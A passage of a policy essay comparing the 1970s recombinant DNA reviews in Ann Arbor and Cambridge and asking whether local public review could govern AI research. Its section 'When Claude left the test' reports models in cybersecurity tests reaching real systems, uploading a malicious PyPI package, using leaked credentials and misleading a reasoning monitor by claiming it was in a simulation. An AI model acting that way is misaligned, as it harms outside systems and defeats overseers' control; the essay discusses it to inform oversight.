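- Institutions had to write a safety manual for the city to review, and train all laboratory staff.
- Each institution's biohazards committee had to include technicians and at least one outside community member, whom the city's Health Policy Board would approve.
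- Every P3 experiment required a certified host and vector of at least EK2 grade.
- Researchers had to check that their host strains were pure and test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- Institutions had to try to detect host organisms surviving in laboratory workers, including in their intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the health commissioner.
- Premises for P2 and P3 work had to be effectively free of rodents and insects.
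- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review all proposals and visit laboratories.
- Nobody could do experiments that required more than P3 and EK2, and the new committee had to approve any experiment for which the NIH later lowered the precautions.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

The fine was small for Harvard or MIT, so the power to close a laboratory was the more serious threat.

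The EK2 requirement made P3 researchers wait for weakened organisms, much as Wright had wanted in Ann Arbor. The rule on pure strains also partly addressed Arthur Schwartz's worry about contaminated cultures.

Some scientists thought the Cambridge ordinance was too strict. David Baltimore, who had spoken at the Michigan forum, complained to MIT's provost that it kept him from doing research the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Melvin Chalfen, the new health commissioner, was unmoved. He thought that if suitably safe organisms did not exist, the rule gave scientists "a motivation to create them".

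### The two decisions side by side

| | Ann Arbor | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The university's elected Regents | The elected city council |
| Who chose the reviewers | The vice president for research, who appointed only faculty | The city manager, who appointed residents |
| Power to stop work | The Regents could refuse approval; the city used no power | The council imposed a moratorium; afterwards the health commissioner could close laboratories |
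| Time taken | About six months from the first funding vote to approval in May 1976 | About seven and a half months from the first hearing to the ordinance |
| Result | Research approved; P4 work only with the Regents' specific consent | Research approved up to P3 with EK2; anything stricter forbidden |
| Later oversight | Committee C, within the university | The Cambridge Biohazards Committee, within city government |

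Ann Arbor and Cambridge reached similar results in a similar amount of time. In September 1977 The Michigan Daily reported that the Regents had said they would not authorise P4 work either. The main difference was that a Michigan resident who distrusted the university had to ask its own governing board to block the research, while a Cambridge resident could ask officials whom Harvard and MIT did not appoint.

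The way each university handled its plan seems to explain why only Cambridge acted better than greater fear among its officials does, since Wheeler was worried in Ann Arbor too. Michigan debated the plan in public before its final vote, so the city council could treat the matter as settled. Harvard's notice was obscure, and Cambridge councillors had to learn about the laboratory from dissenting biologists and a newspaper. Vellucci's eagerness for a fight and Wald's fame also helped push Cambridge to act. With only two cities to compare, it is hard to say how much each factor mattered.

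### Political theatre or competent judgement?

People who regard the Cambridge episode as political theatre can cite plenty of evidence. Vellucci warned at the hearing of "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". Before a 1982 vote on a site for Ptashne's biotechnology company, the Genetics Institute, he privately told its chief executive that he would "roast" the company in public but wanted it in Cambridge. The Economist's *One city's concern* reported seven months of delays to research. Cambridge Day reports that no known public health crisis has come from recombinant DNA since, in Cambridge or elsewhere.

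The delay disrupted research less than it might seem, because lower-risk experiments continued and Harvard had not finished building its P3 laboratory. MIT already had one, so the delay probably set its researchers back more. The feared epidemic did not happen, but the board had to decide in 1976 without the later safety record.

Maxine Singer, the biochemist who summarised the NIH guidelines, took the opposite view of Cambridge. She said in March 1977 that the board's report "must surely quiet doubts" about laypeople's ability to handle complex technical issues. Her talk appears in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). Singer wanted the research to continue, and she might have praised the board less if it had recommended a ban.

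The board's conditions are better evidence of its competence than her praise. A panel that had merely deferred to the more impressive speakers would have had little reason to ask for tests of bacterial purity or for technicians on safety committees. The board paid the same attention to practical detail when it met again in 1980 to consider a laboratory for the company Biogen. It learned that many buildings near the site used wooden sewer pipes that were more than a century old and notorious for leaking into basements. Biogen confirmed that it would sterilise its waste before putting it into the sewer. Federal reviewers had no particular reason to ask about the pipes, because the NIH guidelines dealt with conditions inside laboratories and did not cover the suitability of a neighbourhood.

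The view of the episode as theater fits the hearings better than the board's work. But the board would probably not have existed without the hearings, because the city manager had seen no reason to intervene.

### What happened to the rules

The NIH soon began to relax its guidelines. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment requirements for some experiments using *E. coli* K12, the host in about 80% of recombinant DNA studies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many researchers using K12 could now notify their institution's biosafety committee instead of sending the NIH details of their experiments.

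Cambridge had required its own committee to approve such reductions, but in spring 1979 the committee's chair warned that, because members had left, the city would have no properly constituted body to enforce the rules. In 1980 an inquiry from Biogen revealed that the city had accidentally repealed the 1977 ordinance in 1978. Harvard and MIT still had to follow the NIH guidelines to keep their grants, but the city's additions to those guidelines had no legal force for about two years, apparently without anyone noticing.

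Congress could also have overridden local rules. Dahl reported in *Senate DNA Bill Draws Vellucci Ire* that Vellucci feared federal bills would "put the cities and towns out of business". A House committee approved a bill that would have put a federal standard above local ones, according to Chira in *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*. But Congress never regulated private recombinant DNA work, so cities remained free to regulate it.

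Other places followed Cambridge. Berkeley, California, passed an ordinance covering hazardous biological research, including recombinant DNA. Cambridge Day counts eight other cities and two states with their own laws, while Scheffler counts ninety communities in Greater Boston alone by 2024. The smaller number probably covers the early laws, which mostly concerned universities. Most of the later Massachusetts rules were a response to companies, which had no NIH grants to lose.

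Biogen's inquiry led the Cambridge council in November 1980 to reactivate the board behind its ordinance, which *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) called "first-in-the-nation." The revised ordinance of April 1981 allowed large-scale commercial work, with annual inspections and health checks for employees. Those doing the work had to pay for professional enforcement staff, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Vellucci cast the only vote against the revised ordinance.

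Scheffler uses company records to argue that firms came to value these rules. Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and one of its executives noted that in Cambridge "the battle [...] has been fought", while the surrounding towns were still uncertain. The company accepted inspections and fees but resisted an annual review of its permit, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a site it might be unable to use.

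The Genetics Institute had a harder time. It first tried to open a laboratory in Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA rules, and 200 residents came to a meeting about it. The city refused it a permit and considered a complete ban. The company then opened in Boston, after another dispute with neighbours, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. Later, banks and landlords asked Cambridge's biohazards committee for proof that a firm had passed the city's review, and the state's biotechnology association promoted a model ordinance based on Cambridge's.

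This is good evidence that firms already drawn to the area preferred settled rules to a new argument in each town, but weaker evidence that strict rules attract an industry. The California company Genentech chose its site partly to avoid local demands for regulation. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and a founder of Biogen, took important experiments to the British government's Porton Down laboratories because he feared delays in Cambridge. In a 1990 survey, two-thirds of companies still worried that local regulation would be an obstacle.

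Jobs and taxes also changed minds in Cambridge. No residents came to the 1982 hearings to oppose Biogen's expansion. That June a technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president had to sample water from nearby sewers and answer officials' questions, but the expansion went ahead. At the ribbon-cutting for the new plant a year later, Vellucci joked that Biogen's treasurer was already on the way to the city offices with the tax payments.

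## Could local public review work for risky AI research?

In June 2026 Cambridge marked fifty years since its recombinant DNA hearings, and some of the organisers recommended its board of residents as a model for governing artificial intelligence. The MIT Museum held a symposium on 12 June that covered AI and synthetic biology as well as the 1970s, according to Cambridge USA's *Existential Risk, Emerging Technology, and Democracy*. Hadley's *Invitation* (2026) announced speakers including the historians Luis Campos and Robin Scheffler, and David Clem, who was a city councillor in 1976. The museum also helped stage a play about the first hearing. Shugart's *Cambridge Once Fought Harvard's DNA Research. Now There's a Play About It* (2026) reports that the museum's director, Michael John Gorman, wanted the audience to take part because he thought the dispute resembled current ones over technology.

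### The case from Cambridge

Gorman made the argument in the Observer that July. In a passage quoted by MIT News, he wrote that people wrongly see only two options for AI, "reckless acceleration or fearful prohibition", and that Cambridge had found a third by involving the public. He accepted that AI is a harder case, because recombinant DNA was "a contained problem in a handful of laboratories", while AI is already in clinics, courts and classrooms. But he credited the Cambridge residents with giving the city both safety and a remarkably innovative industry, according to MIT STS's *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026).

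The claim about safety is weak, because the feared epidemic also did not happen in places without a residents' board. The claim about industry has more support. Phillip Sharp, a co-founder of Biogen, told GBH News that the settled rules "took away a lot of uncertainty". Clem, who went on to develop biotechnology buildings in Cambridge, agreed. Both men profited from the boom, but Jonathan King, who testified against the research and still wishes the rules were stronger, said the rules "didn't stop our colleagues from becoming millionaires and billionaires". He also thinks they improved safety.

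In Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, Campos said that today's technologies may differ from those of 1976, but people weigh their prospects and risks in familiar ways. That is a reason to study the Cambridge hearings, but it doesn't show that a city board could supervise an AI company.

All of these arguments rest on Cambridge, and none cites Michigan. However, *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an Issues in Science and Technology essay on governing AI, wrongly lists Ann Arbor among the places where civic groups "hashed out local regulations". In Ann Arbor, a faculty committee wrote the conditions, the Regents adopted them, and the mayor shelved the only motion that critics brought to the city council.

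The omission matters because an AI company's review of its own experiments is much closer to Michigan's arrangement than to Cambridge's. In Ann Arbor, a largely internal process produced similar safety conditions, so it would have been harder to draw the essay's main lesson from that case, that self-policing by experts is not enough.

### How an AI laboratory differs

Harvard had to rebuild particular rooms to do its P3 experiments, and the city required a public meeting before construction. AI developers need buildings too, and a large data centre is much easier to notice than a P3 laboratory. But an AI team could get around one town's refusal without moving, by renting computers in another state or copying a finished model to another site. The same computers can also run a weather forecast and a hacking test on the same day. Biologists could go elsewhere too, as Walter Gilbert did when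 he took experiments to Porton Down, but he had to find another suitable laboratory.

Cambridge's legal power would also be difficult to apply to AI research. The city acted to prevent a cause of sickness. The same power might cover AI work on designing germs, but it fits poorly if the likely victim is a company whose database is in another country.

Federal law could further limit local rules, since Congress may not leave cities the gap it left them for recombinant DNA. A broad federal override of state AI laws could block city ordinances too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, said in December 2026 that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. He admitted that a leaked draft of the company's legislative proposals had gone too far in overriding state law, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准*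 (2026).

The Cambridge board had an existing safety standard to work from, the NIH guidelines. Clem remembers the city's ordinance as little more than a ban on P4 work and an extension of those guidelines to privately funded research. The city added more than that, but the guidelines supplied most of the framework. A city board reviewing AI would have no equally settled standard to borrow. Anthropic (2026) says in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that designing tests that give a representative picture of how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. A board could ask whether a company had tested its model, but it would struggle to tell how much a passing result meant.

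Local review of AI research would also have trouble finding witnesses. George Wald and Ruth Hubbard could criticise Harvard's plans while working at Harvard, and they understood the experiments as well as the people proposing them. In AI, a few private firms hold much of the relevant expertise, as demnext argues in *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*. Professors can testify about AI in general but may never have seen the model or test in question, and employees who have seen both may have promised to keep them confidential.

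The NIH could sort experiments by hazard in advance, using the source of the DNA and the host. Its estimates were uncertain, but a biologist could look up the required precautions. The danger of an AI experiment depends much more on what the model turns out to be able to do and what it can access, though some sorting is still possible. For example, a test that removes a model's safeguards and asks it to break into computers is an obvious candidate for strict containment, whoever runs it.

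Finally, Cambridge had time for its review. Its moratorium lasted about six months, and lower-risk work continued. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow and points out that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier but now do most of the programming at the leading developers. A board that took as long as Cambridge's might finish its report on a model after the developer had replaced it.

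That is a good argument against reviewing models one at a time, but a weaker one against setting conditions for a whole class of experiments. A rule requiring a checked barrier between the model and the internet during hacking tests would still apply to the next model. A pause can also have drawbacks besides lost time. Bob Neer, who later helped write Cambridge's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that residents had taken the scientists' willingness to stop as an admission that the work was dangerous.

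A more basic objection is that a city has no business regulating a risk to the whole world. The same objection could have been made in 1976, since nobody expected an escaped organism to stay in one city. Cambridge acted anyway, and it had reason to even if the risk was global, because the laboratory's staff and neighbours would probably be exposed to an escaped bacterium first.

People who live near an AI lab often face no more risk from its research than anyone else, which removes one reason for local review. A model that breaks out of a test in San Francisco is no more likely to attack a computer there than a computer in Singapore. The city can still object to the research, but the people harmed may live elsewhere and have no vote there.

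### Reviews that already exist

American universities have ethics boards for research on people, but under federal rules, these boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A project to build a better hacking agent might not come before them. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, fills some of this gap. Researchers seeking certain university grants must explain how their project could harm society and what they will do about it, and they receive the money only after a faculty panel has reviewed their answers.

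Because the panel controls the money, it has influence over researchers who need grants. But its members are those researchers' colleagues, as on Michigan's Committee B, and it has no power over a company that pays for its own work. *Where better than universities?* (Boles, 2026) reports Ifeoma Ajunwa's argument that universities are the right place to scrutinise AI's ethical questions. Universities are well suited to that debate, but companies develop the most capable models.

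Citizens' assemblies come closer to the Cambridge board in membership. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 people chosen at random to discuss AI policy, and Cambridge held a town hall on AI in 2025. Neither could approve or stop an experiment. Residents have had more practical influence over data centres, because these need water, electricity and land.

### The computing centre near Ypsilanti

The University of Michigan is itself in a local dispute over a $1.25 billion computing centre it plans to build in Ypsilanti Township, near Ann Arbor, with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory. In November 2026 the Regents voted seven to one to spend $785 million on construction, according to *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"* (Giella, 2026). The centre would start with 50 megawatts of power and might later need 100. The university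 says the centre will serve medicine, engineering, clean energy and national security, and objects to calling it a data centre.

The university doesn't have to follow Ypsilanti Township's zoning or get its approval, because Michigan's constitution gives public universities enough autonomy to be exempt (Michigan Public, 2026). The township accepts this in its *Data Center Information*, although its trustees voted unanimously to oppose a Los Alamos nuclear research facility anywhere in the township.

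So local bodies have targeted the services that the building needs. Michigan Public (2026) reported in April that the area's water utility had adopted a 12-month moratorium. The township then passed a six-month halt on major electrical infrastructure, which 404 Media's *Township Fights Nuclear Weapons Data Center By Passing a Moratorium* describes as a delaying tactic. *Ypsilanti Township fight over U-M computing center intensifies with moratorium* (LeClaire, 2026) reports a construction pause, possibly the same measure, meant to give officials time to check whether their land rules could handle such a large project. The university threatened legal action over a utility moratorium, according to Planet Detroit.

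Residents have objected to the centre's possible uses as well as its local effects. At a township meeting attended by about 80 of them, speakers raised concerns about the Huron River, higher utility bills, drone warfare and surveillance, Planet Detroit reported. The university says the centre will not draw water from the river or return any to it. A Los Alamos official has confirmed that the centre would be used for nuclear weapons research.

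Local officials can measure the water and noise fairly easily, but they are much less able to find out what the computers will run. In August they complained that too many details were secret (Gardner, 2026, *U-M affirms Ypsilanti $1.2B computing center site; township officials vow fight*). The local congresswoman, Debbie Dingell, wrote in a letter that the university's first two public events had not been real town halls, and asked for a two-way discussion (Debbie Dingell's office, 2026). Her earlier letter had asked about noise, the burden on emergency services and the site's classification as a high-value target (Debbie Dingell's office, 2026). The last question connects the research to the neighbours' safety, because a foreign enemy would have little reason to attack a weather forecasting centre.

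For most other purposes, though, an electrical moratorium is a poor way to review research. If the township wins, it will delay the medical work along with the weapons work, and if it loses, nobody will have examined either. Cambridge's questions about rats and sewers addressed routes by which bacteria might get out, but the size of a substation is almost no help in judging whether the software it powers is dangerous.

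Three state lawmakers want to make the university follow local zoning rules on land it acquires after 1 January 2027, according to MLive's *Lawmakers aim to force University of Michigan to follow local zoning rules* (2026). The proposal wouldn't cover the Ypsilanti site, which the university bought in March 2026. It would need a constitutional amendment and a statewide vote, and it would give townships a say over buildings but not experiments.

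### When Claude left the test

A case in which some experiments went wrong shows more clearly how hard it is to review the experiments themselves. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a secret hidden on a target computer. An outside partner had built all of them. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet.

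In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic later re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

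Suppose Anthropic had an internal committee like Michigan's, which approved each type of experiment and inspected the equipment. The committee could have seen the test designs and every record. It would probably have approved the tests based on those documents, since the models were supposed to be offline. But Committee C had wanted an independent firm to retest safety hoods that the manufacturers' contractor had already passed. The equivalent here would be for someone other than the test's builder to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before anyone started the model. That check would probably have found the mistake, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

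The committee might also have borrowed the NIH's idea of two barriers. Anthropic had switched off the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests, because they would interfere with the measurement. The remaining barriers were the isolation and the model's own restraint, and both failed. Public testers can make risky choices too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during its own testing, again without the safeguards, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

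An internal committee that met monthly could not have intervened during a run, because each run lasted only about 10 to 34 hours. The committee would have had to insist on automatic monitoring beforehand. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it was misled by the model's talk of a simulation. The committee would also have depended on management to accept an expensive refusal. At Michigan, elected Regents made the final decision, and an AI company has no equivalent.

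Suppose San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters, had a board of residents like Cambridge's. Its members could have asked, without understanding the code, what would happen if the test were connected to the internet by mistake. They could have recommended an independent check or, if an ordinance allowed it, required companies in the city to get one. But they would first have needed to know that the tests existed. The city also could not have shut down an outside partner's computers in another state, though it could have closed an office in San Francisco.

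A duty to report accidents would not have told the board much sooner either. Anthropic announced three of the incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed the fourth, which had happened in January. The company could not have reported an accident it had not noticed, so a useful rule would have required it to look for accidents.

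Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company's own search had missed it. METR then got access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks, and staff may share confidential information with it. Commercial secrecy therefore doesn't rule out outside review. But METR has this access because Anthropic agreed to give it, and a city board could not count on the same access.

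### National powers and local people

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a national law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on the speed at which AI improves itself, and measures to pace the development of the most advanced models. He would also let safety concerns delay or block a model's release. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. He heads a company that the law would cover, so he has an interest in its details.

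Embedded evaluators could have known far more about the Claude tests than a city board, and a national rule would still apply if the work moved to another state. But blocking a release would have been too late, because these models did their damage in tests that Anthropic runs before release. Requiring more tests could even create more chances for the same accident. The NIH guidelines avoided this problem by setting conditions for the experiment itself. An AI law would need to do the same for dangerous tests, by requiring isolation that someone independent has checked.

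Amodei's five elements do not include a role for lay people. Specialists could fill all the posts he describes, and they might share assumptions about which risks are worth taking. A panel of residents, chosen the way Cambridge chose its board, could question those assumptions while working for a national regulator instead of a city. The embedded evaluators would give the panel the access that a local board lacks. The panel would lose a local board's knowledge of its own neighbourhood, which was valuable when the worry was a leaking sewer but would not have helped much with a malicious package on PyPI.
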